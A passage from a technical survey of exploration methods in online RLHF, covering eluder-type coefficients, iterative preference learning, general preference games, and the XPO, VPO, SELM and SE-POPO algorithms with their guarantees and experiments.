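Σ_t E_{π_t}[e_t] ≤ μ · Σ_t Σ_{s<t} E_{π_s}[e_t²] + K/(4μ),

where π_t is the policy of the t-th hypothesis. Choosing the best μ turns the right side into √(K · S), with S for the double sum, which is the main term of the GEC. For squared errors, data from the learner's own policies and the small values of μ that a regret bound uses, the two coefficients agree up to constants. The GEC is more general in its loss and in its exploration policies.

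| Coefficient | New error | Old error |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | squared average error under a new policy | squared error under earlier policies |
| GEC | predicted minus true value of a hypothesis's own policy | any chosen loss on data from earlier exploration policies |
| Online decoupling coefficient | average error under a hypothesis's own policy | squared error under earlier hypotheses' policies |
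| Eluder coefficient | error at one new input | squared error at earlier inputs |
| Decoupling coefficient | average error of models on their own actions | squared error on other models' actions in the same round |

The generalized eluder dimension is different from the generalized eluder coefficient, despite the similar name. *Variance-Aware Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses the dimension to bound a generalized decoupling coefficient. For linear rewards with d features, that decoupling coefficient is of order d, up to logarithmic factors.

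Comparisons complicate the decoupling argument. When rewards are observed, the term that favors high predicted values does not contain the chosen action, so it needs no decoupling. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) shows that the term does contain a chosen action when there are two actions per round, and modifies the term so that the argument still works.

### One policy to exploit and one to explore

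Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) applied eluder-type arguments to KL-regularized RLHF in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume the Bradley-Terry model and a linear reward ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩, where φ(x,y) is a known d-dimensional feature vector of length at most 1 and θ is an unknown vector of length at most B. They use linear rewards for clarity and state that the analysis extends to general classes through eluder-type measures.

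Their algorithm collects comparisons in batches of m. One policy, the main agent, is the one that training should improve. Another, the enhancer, supplies the second response of each pair. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Fit θ̂ to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Let the main agent π₁ be the best KL-regularized policy for this estimate. It has no exploration bonus.
3. Let the enhancer π₂ be the policy with the greatest uncertainty relative to π₁, among policies whose distance from π₁ the uncertainty can justify.
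4. Sample one response from each policy for m prompts, and have a labeller compare them.

Let φ(π) be the average features of a policy π's responses, and let Σ be λI plus 1/m times the sum of zzᵀ over past comparisons, where z is the difference in features between the two responses. The uncertainty U(π, π₁) is the square root of (φ(π) − φ(π₁))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(π) − φ(π₁)). The policy π is a permitted enhancer if β times its KL divergence from π₁ is at most w · U(π, π₁). Here w is the error of the estimate θ̂ and is of order √(d/(γ²m)) up to logarithms, where γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) is the slope of the sigmoid at B.

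The constraint keeps the optimal policy π⋆ among the candidates. Because π₁ is the exact best policy for θ̂,

J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π₁) = ⟨θ⋆ − θ̂, φ(π⋆) − φ(π₁)⟩ − β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π₁),

where θ⋆ is the true parameter. The inner product is at most w · U(π⋆, π₁) by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the left side is never negative. So β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π₁) is at most w · U(π⋆, π₁), which is the constraint itself. The enhancer has the greatest uncertainty of all permitted policies, so U(π⋆, π₁) is at most U(π₂, π₁), and the main agent's shortfall is at most w · U(π₂, π₁).

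The next batch compares exactly π₁ with π₂. If their uncertainty is large, the batch increases the determinant of Σ by a constant factor, and the elliptical potential argument limits how often this can happen. Within about d · log d iterations, the uncertainty must at some point be of constant size, and the main agent's shortfall is then of order w. With m = d/(γ²ε²), this is ε, leaving out logarithms. The total is of order

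d² / (γ²ε²)

comparisons, again up to logarithms. The guarantee holds for at least one of the main agents, and a validation set has to identify it.

The number of iterations is the smallest n with n ≥ d · log n, ignoring small solutions such as n = 1. For d = 10, this gives 36 iterations. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, each batch contains about 25,900 comparisons, for a total of about 930,000. For d = 100, the total is about 168 million. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

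Xiong and colleagues also analyse a simpler option in which the enhancer is always the reference policy. The shortfall then includes a term that depends on how well the data cover the difference in features between π⋆ and π_ref. Starting from a diverse offline dataset keeps this term small, and new comparisons of π₁ with π_ref can reduce it further because π₁ moves towards π⋆.

They argue that their bound favours training a separate reward model, because the bound depends on the complexity of the reward, not of the language model. Judging politeness, for example, takes a much smaller network than writing polite answers. But this advantage disappears in the DPO version, where the language model is also the reward model.

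### General preferences

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, dropped the hidden reward. They need a finite class 𝒫 of preference functions that contains the true one, P⋆. Each function gives the probability that one response beats another, and the probabilities for the two orders of a pair must add up to 1. Preferences may be cyclic. The objective is a game between two policies,

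J(π₁, π₂) = E[ P⋆(y₁ beats y₂ | x) ] − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref),

in which π₁ maximizes and π₂ minimizes. The game has a unique equilibrium, and both players use the same policy there. The goal is a main agent whose value against its worst opponent is within ε of the equilibrium value. When β is negligible, such a policy wins with probability at least 1/2 − ε against every other policy in the class.

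The game differs from maximizing reward even if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, because its objective is the probability of winning rather than the size of the reward difference. If the log-odds of winning replaced P⋆, the game would split into two separate copies of the usual KL-regularized problem.

The main agent is again greedy and plays the equilibrium of the best-fitting preference function, which Ye and colleagues assume they can compute. The enhancer looks for responses on which the preference functions disagree. The counting argument carries over from the linear case. If the sum of squared ratios over batches is at most d, at least one of 2d batches has a squared ratio of at most 1/2. A batch size of order log|𝒫|/ε² is then enough for an error of order ε, so the total is about d · log|𝒫| / ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. There is no 1/γ² factor because the objective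 uses preference probabilities directly. According to *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), the earlier guarantee for general preferences implies regret of order √T.

For a fixed dataset of n comparisons, Ye and colleagues bound the shortfall of a cautious algorithm by

4 · √( 2 log(|𝒫|/δ) · C / n ),

where C measures how well the data cover comparisons of the equilibrium policy with any opponent. They expect C to be enormous for language models. Earlier RLHF experiments reported average probability ratios between trained and initial models above e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰. If C were that large and log(|𝒫|/δ) were only 10, a shortfall of 0.1 would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ comparisons. Online exploration replaces C with d, which is an improvement only if d is much smaller.

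Ye and colleagues also trained reward models and preference models on the same data. On the reasoning part of a standard test set, the preference model was 80.7 per cent accurate and the reward model 74.2 per cent when both were trained from one base model. With a larger base model, the figures were 94.8 and 87.8 per cent. On the other parts of the test set, the two types of model differed by less than two points. The preference model may have done better on reasoning because it takes both responses as input together, so the gap does not necessarily mean that human preferences are cyclic.

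### What the experiments ran

Neither enhancer can be implemented exactly with a neural network. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty has no closed form for such networks and use heuristics instead. Xie and colleagues class the method of Ye and colleagues among those that are infeasible to implement as written.

In their main experiment, Xiong and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to be a helpful assistant. A larger reward model replaced human labellers and also graded the results. The online run started with 25,000 comparisons and collected 52,000 more over three iterations of DPO, with the initial model as the second policy. The offline methods had the same total number of comparisons from the start.

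| Method | New labels during training | Average reward | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | no | 0.27 | – |
| Offline DPO | no | 2.15 | 0.50 |
| Rejection sampling with DPO | no | 2.25 | 0.54 |
| The same in several steps | no | 2.59 | 0.63 |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 2.67 | 0.67 |

Iterative DPO did best, with a gain of 0.52 over offline DPO, but a method that collects no new labels gained 0.44. It trains a reward model on the original data and uses it to label the language model's own responses. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on fresh responses, regardless of the source of the labels.

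A larger experiment used an explicit heuristic for exploration, in which the model wrote eight responses to each prompt and a reward model selected the best. After three iterations, the model's length-corrected win rate against a version of GPT-4 rose to 24.2 per cent, higher than that of offline DPO or a method that fine-tunes on the best responses. But the experiment did not include iterative DPO without the selection step, so the effect of exploration is unclear.

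Selecting the best of eight also differs greatly from maximizing uncertainty, because it favours responses that the reward model already rates highly and can raise the probability of any response by at most a factor of eight. If the initial model gives a good response with probability one in a million, best-of-eight selection returns it with probability at most eight in a million. The theoretical enhancer may change the probabilities much more if the uncertainty is large enough. The number of iterations differs as well, since the theorem's schedule would allow three only for a reward with about two features.

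### Several turns with tools

Xiong, Shi and colleagues extended the approach to models that solve mathematical problems with a code interpreter. In each of up to H turns, the model writes reasoning and code, and the interpreter returns an output. Preferences compare whole exchanges and follow the Bradley-Terry model with a utility u, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The KL penalty applies only to the model's turns.

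The formula behind DPO gains one term. Write s_h for the history before turn h, a_h for what the model writes in that turn, and V_h(s_h) for the best achievable regularized value from there. Working backwards from the last turn gives

u = V₁(x) + β · Σ_h log( π⋆(a_h|s_h) / π_ref(a_h|s_h) ) + Σ_{h<H} ( V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − E[ V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) | s_h, a_h ] ).

V₁(x) cancels in a comparison of two exchanges for the same prompt. The last sum comes from randomness in the tool's outputs, so it is zero if the same code always returns the same output. The DPO loss then still applies, as long as it excludes the interpreter's output tokens.

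If the outputs are random or unknown, the analysis needs a class of transition models that contains the true one, and an eluder-type condition on that class in addition to the eluder coefficient of the utilities. The condition requires that when a transition model fits the exchanges from all earlier policies, its errors on the exchanges of new policies add up slowly. Suppose a database opens with only one of a million unrelated passwords. Even if the utility is fully known, a wrong model of the database can be right about every password tried so far and wrong about the next, so the condition holds only with a coefficient on the order of a million. In ordinary chat the condition is unnecessary because the transitions are known.

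The multi-turn method, whose only feedback came from checking final answers, raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on GSM8K (school problems) and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on MATH (competition problems). A newer 9-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 84.1 to 86.3 per cent on GSM8K and from 51.0 to 54.5 per cent on MATH. The starting points are the same models after supervised fine-tuning, so these gains measure the effect of preference training as a whole and not the effect of exploration.

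## May 2024: exploratory preference optimization

The enhancer policies in the previous section maximize an uncertainty that nobody can compute for a neural network. In May 2024, three groups independently replaced them with one extra term in the DPO loss. Xie and colleagues proved the most general guarantee, for an algorithm called exploratory preference optimization (XPO). They first proved that online DPO can fail without such a term, even with only two possible responses.

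### How online DPO fails with two responses

Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, adds the comparison to its data and minimizes the DPO loss on everything collected so far. Xie and colleagues state in Proposition 2.1 that for every β below about 0.087 there is a problem on which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds has a value at least 1/8 below the best. For β = 0.01, this is about 134,000 rounds.

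The problem has one prompt and two responses, a rare one with reward 1 and a common one with reward 1/2. The reference policy gives the rare response with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), which is about 1 in 268,000 for β = 0.01. The policy class contains only π_ref and the optimal policy π⋆, which for this β gives the rare response almost every time. The value of π⋆ is 0.875 (a reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of 0.125), and the value of π_ref is 0.5.

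Online DPO starts from π_ref, so its first comparison is almost certainly between the common response and itself. The implicit rewards then cancel, and the DPO loss is log 2 for both policies, so the algorithm may keep π_ref. It learns nothing until the rare response appears, which happens in any one round with probability at most 2ε. The chance of not seeing it in 1/(2ε) rounds is about 37 per cent.

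The proof assumes that the algorithm breaks ties in favour of π_ref. A learner that switched to π⋆ after the first round would succeed immediately, but the DPO loss does not favour this choice. Offline DPO and iterative DPO with large batches fail on the same construction.

The number of wasted rounds grows from about 260 at β = 0.02 to about 36 billion at β = 0.005. Coverability is at most 2 for every β because there are only two responses, so the problem itself is easy. Online DPO fails because it relies on π_ref to produce the rare response.

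### The XPO algorithm

XPO starts with π₁ = π_ref. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a prompt x_t, one response y_t from the current policy π_t and a second response ỹ_t from π_ref.
2. Ask a labeller to compare them, and add the result to the data.
3. Choose the next policy by solving

π_{t+1} = argmin_{π∈Π} { α · Σ_{i≤t} log π(ỹ_i|x_i) + L_t(π) },

where L_t is the DPO loss on all comparisons so far and α > 0 sets the strength of the exploration bonus. After T rounds, a validation set identifies the best of the policies.

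The bonus favours policies that give a low probability to the reference policy's responses. To see why this amounts to optimism, take the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) and shift it so that it averages zero under π_ref. The best policy for this reward is π itself, and the value that the reward predicts for π is

V̂ = −β · E_{y∼π_ref}[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Lowering the average of log π on reference responses by one unit therefore raises the predicted value by β. In the three-response example, the formula gives 0.309 for the true model and 0.738 for the rival that overrates C, the same values as before. XPO thus favors policies whose implicit rewards predict a high value, as long as they fit the comparisons. Earlier optimistic algorithms searched a confidence set for the model with the highest predicted value, whereas XPO only needs the gradient of a slightly different loss.

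In the two-response problem, the bonus breaks the tie between π_ref and π⋆. The common response has log-probability close to 0 under π_ref and −37.5 under π⋆ (for β = 0.01), so any positive α makes XPO switch to π⋆ after the first round. Almost every later comparison is then between the rare response and the common one.

A variant of the problem shows why α must not be too large. The two policies stay the same, but both responses now have reward 1/2, so π_ref is optimal and the other policy, π_rare, overrates the rare response. Each response is equally likely to win a comparison. On average, each comparison adds 0.031 more to π_rare's DPO loss than to π_ref's, while the bonus gives π_rare an advantage of 37.5α in every round. If α is above about 0.0008, the bonus outweighs the evidence and XPO stays with the wrong policy. If α is smaller, XPO alternates between the two policies and runs π_rare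 in a share of about 1,200α of all rounds, with a regret of 0.125 each time. For α = 0.00001, that is 1.2 per cent of rounds. Longer training therefore requires a smaller α, and the theorem sets it roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

The same variant shows why the second response comes from the reference policy. If both came from the current policy, they would almost always be identical, whichever of the two policies was running, so there would be no way to tell from the comparisons whether the rare response was better than the common one or equal to it. Xie and colleagues state, without proof, that sampling both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration for small β even if π_ref has good coverage.

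The general version of XPO can draw the second response from any fixed policy, or from some policies that depend on the data, such as a random earlier policy. The bonus then uses responses from the same source. The guarantees also hold under two common modifications, adding further comparisons from π_ref and running fewer rounds with larger batches.

### From DPO to a regret bound

The proof starts from the formula behind DPO, which for the optimal policy reads

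β log( π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − V⋆(x),

where V⋆(x) is the best achievable regularized value for the prompt. The formula also holds when each token counts as a separate action, because the next state is certain once the model has chosen a token. For a policy built from some other value function f, the right side has f's own value for the prompt in place of V⋆(x) and gains the sum of f's Bellman errors along the response. A policy that fits the comparisons therefore implicitly approximates Q⋆, the function that gives the best achievable value after each possible next token, although the algorithm never computes a Bellman error. The GOLF algorithm had to assume completeness, because random next states add noise to squared Bellman errors. Here there is no such noise, and realizability is enough.

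The second step splits the regret. Let e_π(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y) be the error of π's implicit reward. The value J_β(π) is minus the average of e_π over π's own responses, so

J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π) = E_π[e_π] − E_{π⋆}[e_{π⋆}].

By the previous step, e_{π⋆} is the same for all responses to a prompt, so its average does not change if the responses come from some other policy ν. Adding and subtracting E_ν[e_π] gives Lemma 3.1:

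J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π) = ( E_π[e_π] − E_ν[e_π] ) + β · E_ν[ log π − log π⋆ ].

With ν = π_ref, the bracketed term is the prediction error on new responses, and the last term is the negative of the overestimate of the best achievable value. Up to a constant factor, the last term is the bonus of π minus the bonus of π⋆, so the bonus is exactly the quantity that appears in the regret.

The third step transfers accuracy from old responses to new ones. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the relevant error is Δ_π(x,y,ỹ) = e_π(x,y) − e_π(x,ỹ). Definition C.1 adapts the sequential extrapolation coefficient to these errors:

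SEC_pref(T) = max Σ_{t=1}^{T} ( E_t[Δ_{π_t}] )² / max{ V_max², Σ_{i<t} E_i[ Δ_{π_t}² ] },

where the outer maximum is over sequences of T policies from Π. E_i is the average over prompts, with y from π_i and ỹ from π_ref, and V_max sets the scale of the implicit rewards. Like the GEC, this version pairs each policy with its own error.

Write I_t for the t-th ratio in the sum and S_t for the accumulated squared error in its denominator. For every η > 0,

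E_t[Δ_{π_t}] ≤ I_t/(2η) + (η/2) · ( V_max² + S_t ).

Over T rounds the ratios add up to at most SEC_pref(T), so it remains to bound S_t and the bonus term.

The fourth step uses the fact that π_t minimizes the loss plus the bonus. With high probability, the squared Hellinger distances between any policy's preference probabilities and the true ones, summed over past rounds, are at most its excess DPO loss over π⋆ plus 2 log(|Π|/δ). Since π⋆ was also available, the excess loss of π_t cannot exceed what it gains through the bonus. Converting preference probabilities into rewards, Xie and colleagues obtain, up to constants,

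κ · S_t + α(t−1) · E_{π_ref}[ log π_t − log π⋆ ] ≤ log(|Π|T/δ) + (α/β) · V_max · √( (t−1) · log(|Π|T/δ) ).

The constant κ = 1/(8(R_max + V_max)e^{2R_max})² is the price of the conversion, and the last term covers the sampling error of the bonus.

This inequality allows π_t to fit the data somewhat worse than π⋆ in return for a higher predicted value. It also limits how far the predicted value can fall below the true optimum. Unlike algorithms that search a confidence set, XPO therefore needs no guarantee that its model is optimistic in every round.

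The left side contains the same two quantities as the regret. Setting η = βκ/(αT) gives them the right relative weights, and the average regret is then at most of order

α · SEC_pref(T)/(βκ) + β · log(|Π|T/δ) · log T/(αT) + V_max · √( log(|Π|T/δ)/T ).

Increasing α raises the first term and lowers the second. The best α balances the two, but it depends on SEC_pref(T), which nobody knows for a language model, so developers have to tune α.

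### The guarantees and what they assume

With that choice of α, Theorem 3.1′ states that with probability at least 1 − δ the best of XPO's policies has a shortfall of at most order

(V_max + R_max) · e^{2R_max} · √( SEC_pref(T) · log(|Π|T/δ) · log T / T ).

Lemma C.1 bounds SEC_pref(T) by a constant times C_cov · log T when the second response always comes from the same policy. The proof is the potential argument for coverability. Because the second response's policy is fixed, it contributes the same factor to the probability of a given pair in every round. This factor cancels from the ratio of new to old probabilities, so only the first response matters. If the second response's policy changes with the data, the theorem still holds but the lemma does not apply.

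Combining the two results gives Theorem 3.1, in which C_cov · log²T replaces SEC_pref(T) · log T. Leaving out logarithms, XPO thus needs about

(V_max + R_max)² · e^{4R_max} · C_cov · log|Π| / ε²

comparisons for a policy within ε of the best. This is the familiar d · log|Π| / ε² with coverability as d. In the two-response problem, V_max is 0.375 for every small β and C_cov is at most 2, so the bound does not grow as β shrinks, whereas online DPO's cost grows exponentially in 1/β. Since 1/β does not appear in an exponent, one can also let β fall as a power of 1/T and obtain a guarantee for raw reward.

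The preference SEC is also small for some classes with large coverability. If rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, SEC_pref(T) and log|Π| are both of order d up to logarithmic factors, and the shortfall is at most of order R_max · e^{2R_max} · √(d²/T). With finitely many states |S| and actions |A|, the shortfall is at most of order R_max · e^{2R_max} · √(H|S|²|A|²/T). The second bound is not very informative for language models, because |S| counts every possible beginning of a response as a separate state.

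Most of the assumptions have appeared before. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the class must contain π⋆. The result covers any task with a random starting state and deterministic transitions, even unknown ones. This includes ordinary text generation, but not tools that return random outputs. (For general tasks with several steps, the theorem uses coverability of whole trajectories, which can be much larger than coverability of states and actions. For text the two are equal, because each state contains everything written so far.)

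A new assumption bounds how far any policy in the class can move from the reference policy. For every response,

| log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) | ≤ V_max/β.

Xie and colleagues note that developers can measure and control this ratio. The assumption alone implies only that coverability is at most exp(V_max/β), which follows from using π_ref as the covering distribution. In the two-response problem with β = 0.01, this bound is e^37.5, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, although the true coverability is at most 2.

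The factor e^{4R_max} in the number of comparisons is about 55 for a reward range of 1 and 485 million for a range of 5. The corresponding factor for the optimistic algorithm of Wang, Liu and Jin is about 22,600 at a range of 5. XPO's proof gives a larger factor because the implicit reward of a wrong policy can lie outside the true reward range, where the sigmoid is even flatter. Later work removed the exponential dependence on the reward range.

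The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of its objective in every round. The objective is non-convex, even for log-linear policies π(a|s) ∝ exp(⟨φ(s,a), θ⟩/β). For these policies, the DPO loss alone is a convex logistic regression, but adding the bonus makes the objective non-convex unless β is at least of the order of R_max. As β goes to 0, the objective approaches the older optimistic objectives, which are intractable in general. Optimization is therefore likely to be hardest for small β, where deliberate exploration matters most. XPO replaces a search over a confidence set with a differentiable loss that existing software can minimize approximately, but nobody has proved that gradient descent finds the minimum.

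### Two concurrent algorithms

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reach almost the same loss from the side of reward modelling. Their algorithm, VPO, chooses the reward model r that minimizes

ℓ(r) − α · max_π J_β(r, π),

where ℓ is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons and J_β(r, π) is the value of π if r is the true reward. On its own, this objective has no minimum. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the likelihood unchanged but raises the value by that constant. Cen and colleagues therefore require rewards to average zero under a fixed calibration policy π_cal. The best value then equals −β · E_{π_cal}[log π − log π_ref], which is the formula for V̂ above with π_cal in place of π_ref, and the objective turns into the DPO loss plus αβ · E_{π_cal}[log π].

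Minimizing this term is the same as maximizing the KL divergence of π_cal from π, so the bonus pushes the policy away from π_cal. Reversing the bonus's sign gives a pessimistic algorithm for offline data that keeps the policy close to π_cal. Because the choice of π_cal is flexible, Cen and colleagues can interpret the other two algorithms as versions of VPO.

Their guarantees cover only linear function approximation. Xie and colleagues add that the guarantee in the first version depends exponentially on the KL-regularization parameter β. Some dependence of this kind is unsurprising, because online VPO draws both responses from the current policy, which makes nearly every comparison in the two-response problem useless when β is small.

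*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the third algorithm, SELM. It adds a term to the objective for fitting the reward model, equal to the highest regularized value any policy could achieve under that model minus the average reward of the reference policy's responses. Subtracting the average removes the arbitrary constant in the reward, as VPO's calibration does. Solving for the best policy again leaves the DPO loss plus a multiple of E_{π_ref}[log π].

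Zhang and colleagues also argue that the extra term directs exploration towards promising responses, whereas DPO favours unseen responses indiscriminately. Their Theorem 5.1 states that the term lowers the probability of responses from the policy that minimizes a model's implicit reward plus a KL penalty for departing from that model. But the proof shows that this policy is π_ref for every model. The theorem therefore restates that the term lowers the probability of reference responses, and does not distinguish good unseen responses from bad ones. That distinction has to come from the comparisons and the structure of the class.

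The first version of SELM had no bound on sample complexity. The second version added one, using a preference-based GEC. This is the smallest d for which every sequence of policies satisfies

Σ_t E_t[Δ_{π_t}]/β ≤ √( d · Σ_t Σ_{s<t} E_s[ Δ_{π_t}² ]/β² ) + 4√(dT).

(The printed definition uses the error of the older policy π_s in the second sum. This appears to be a misprint, since the likelihood argument concerns the current policy's error on old data.) The Cauchy-Schwarz step that leads from the SEC to the GEC also shows that a small preference SEC makes this coefficient small, up to a factor that depends on the range of the log-ratios. For log-linear policies with d features, it is of order d up to logarithmic factors.

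Theorem 5.3 of Zhang and colleagues bounds the regret by order √( d · e^{2B} · T · log(|Π|/δ) ), where B is the largest absolute value of log(π/π_ref) over all policies in the class and all responses. (The last step of their proof gives e^{4B} instead of e^{2B}.) They write B as R_max, but B is not the reward range. In the two-response problem with β = 0.01, the reward range is 0.5 and B is 37.5, so e^{2B} is about 4 × 10³². As stated, the bound does not rule out the failure that Proposition 2.1 describes, whereas XPO's bound does because it depends only polynomially on the range of β log(π/π_ref).

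Zhang and colleagues credit the proof technique to the XPO paper and acknowledge that the algorithm they analysed differs somewhat from the one they tested.

| | XPO | VPO | SELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that the bonus makes less likely | from the reference policy | from a fixed calibration policy | from the reference policy |
| Second response in the analysed algorithm | from the reference policy | from the current policy | from the reference policy |
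| Coefficient or structure in the guarantee | preference SEC or coverability | linear function approximation | preference-based GEC, added later |
| Main restriction on policies | β log(π/π_ref) bounded by V_max | linear class | log(π/π_ref) bounded by B |

### The experiments of 2024

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. They ran three iterations, each with a large batch of prompts and two responses per prompt. They used a preference model of similar size instead of human labellers. The baseline was iterative DPO with the same set-up and α = 0. Two of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, use a strong language model to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

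| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Iterative DPO, iteration 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| XPO, iteration 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| Iterative DPO, iteration 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| XPO, iteration 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| Iterative DPO, iteration 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, iteration 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
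| Best and worst of eight responses | 31.70 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

XPO scored 2.0 points higher than iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. But Xie and colleagues warn that results on these benchmarks can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so a single run of each method cannot establish that XPO is better. The last row shows a model that another group trained from the same starting point, using four times as many responses and keeping only the best and worst of eight. It scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K and lower on Arena-Hard.

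The tested algorithm also differed from the one in the theorem. It drew both responses from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues warn against for small β, and applied the bonus to those responses instead of to reference responses. They set α to 0.00001 in the first iteration, 0.000005 in the second and 0 in the third. The third iteration was therefore ordinary DPO training, and the bonus could affect the final model only through the earlier iterations. For stability, they clipped the log-ratios in the bonus at ±500, which corresponds to a V_max of 50 at β = 0.1.

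The margins in the SELM experiments were similar. Zhang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a public set of about 61,000 comparisons, with a small ranking model as the labeller. On AlpacaEval 2, Zephyr-7B improved from 8.01 to 24.25 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.92 to 34.67. Iterative DPO reached 22.19 and 33.17 after the same number of iterations, so most of the gain came from iterative training itself. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, SELM was ahead of iterative DPO by 0.15 and 0.07 points.

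The tested procedure again differed from the analysed one. For each prompt, the latest model generated one response, and the ranking model compared it with the two responses already in the dataset. Training used the best and worst of the three. Each new policy also became the reference policy for the next iteration, while the proof uses a single π_ref throughout.

Zhang and colleagues varied α for the Zephyr model and found that α = 0.0001 behaved much like plain iterative DPO, while large values made the model too optimistic to be effective. They selected α = 0.0001 for the Llama-3 model. If the bonus is as weak for Llama-3 at this value as it was for Zephyr, it can explain little of the difference between SELM and DPO.

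Neither group estimated coverability, the preference SEC or the preference-based GEC for the models it trained. The experiments therefore do not test whether these coefficients predict how many comparisons a language model needs.

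## 2025: removing the exponential dependence on the reward range

XPO's guarantee multiplies the coverability coefficient by e^{4R_max}, so the bound can be useless even for a class with excellent coverage. Suppose a prompt has two responses whose rewards differ by 10. Coverability is at most 2, and the better response wins 99.995 per cent of the time, so a single comparison almost certainly identifies it. Yet the factor in the bound is e^40, or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

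In February 2025, Chen, Chen and colleagues presented what they describe as the first online RLHF algorithm whose sample complexity grows only polynomially with R_max, in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. They credit Xie and colleagues with asking whether the exponential factor could be avoided and conjecturing that it might not be.

### A flat sigmoid and a weak opponent

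Comparisons provide information about win probabilities, but regret depends on rewards. At a reward gap of z, a small error in the gap changes the win probability by that error times the slope of the sigmoid, σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Converting an error in probability into an error in reward therefore requires dividing by this slope, which shrinks like e^{−z}.

| Reward gap | Win probability | Slope | Reward error per unit of probability error | Comparisons to rule out a gap of one more |
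|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.00665 | 150 | 1,220 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0000454 | 22,000 | 179,000 |

The last column gives the number of comparisons after which the true gap is, on average, about twenty times as likely as the larger one. This number grows like e^z. Many proofs give bounds that grow like e^{2z} instead, because they use squared errors in probability without accounting for the smaller random variation in lopsided comparisons.

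The number of comparisons a learner needs depends on which responses the labeller compares. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 9 and 10, and the learner wants to know which of the two good ones is better. If the labeller compares them directly, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time, and about 7 comparisons make the right order twenty times as likely as the reverse. If the labeller instead compares each with the bad response, the responses with rewards 9 and 10 win 99.988 and 99.995 per cent of the time respectively, and reaching the same certainty takes about 77,000 comparisons.

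XPO and SELM draw the second response from π_ref, which may produce mostly poor responses. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that this sampling rule can fail for exponentially many rounds. Their example has three responses with rewards 0, R_max − 2 and R_max, and π_ref assigns probability 1/κ to each of the two with higher rewards. With probability at least 1/64, every policy after the first has a shortfall of at least 0.01 for min{κ, e^{R_max}/2} rounds, however strong the bonus is. For R_max = 10 and κ = 20,000, this is about 11,000 rounds.

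In the failing runs, the good responses win every comparison with the bad one. The best fit to these data gives both good responses the maximum reward, so the policy chooses each half the time. For small β, it loses nearly 1 per round. Coverability is at most 3, so a small exploration coefficient doesn't prevent the failure. Some exponential factor is unavoidable for this sampling rule, although e^{4R_max} may be larger than necessary.

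Drawing both responses from the current policy, as VPO does, is not enough either. Li and Yan's second example has a uniform reference policy and three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0. VPO's bonus pushes the policy away from its calibration policy, which here mostly gives the best response. If the first comparison misses that response, later policies almost never produce it, and comparing the two bad responses gives no information about it. With probability at least 0.16, the shortfall stays above 1/2 for e^{r_max/β}/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward that the model class allows. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this is again about 11,000 rounds.

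### Optimism about win rates

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO, repeatedly runs a routine called POPO, which uses a fixed policy π_sam, the sampler, for the second response. Apart from this, POPO's T rounds differ from XPO's only in the bonus, G(π). The next policy maximizes −L_t(π) + α · G(π), where L_t is the DPO loss on all comparisons so far.

The bonus G is the win rate against the sampler that the policy's implicit reward predicts:

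G(π) = E[ σ( β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x) ) ) ], with y from π and y′ from π_sam.

XPO's bonus rises in proportion to the predicted reward. Here, the bonus depends on the predicted win rate against the sampler. That rate is already close to 1 when the predicted reward lead is 5, so raising the lead to 10 adds only 0.007 to the bonus.

The matching measure of performance is preference regret,

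Reg_pref = Σ_t E[ P⋆(y⋆ beats y′) − P⋆(y_t beats y′) ],

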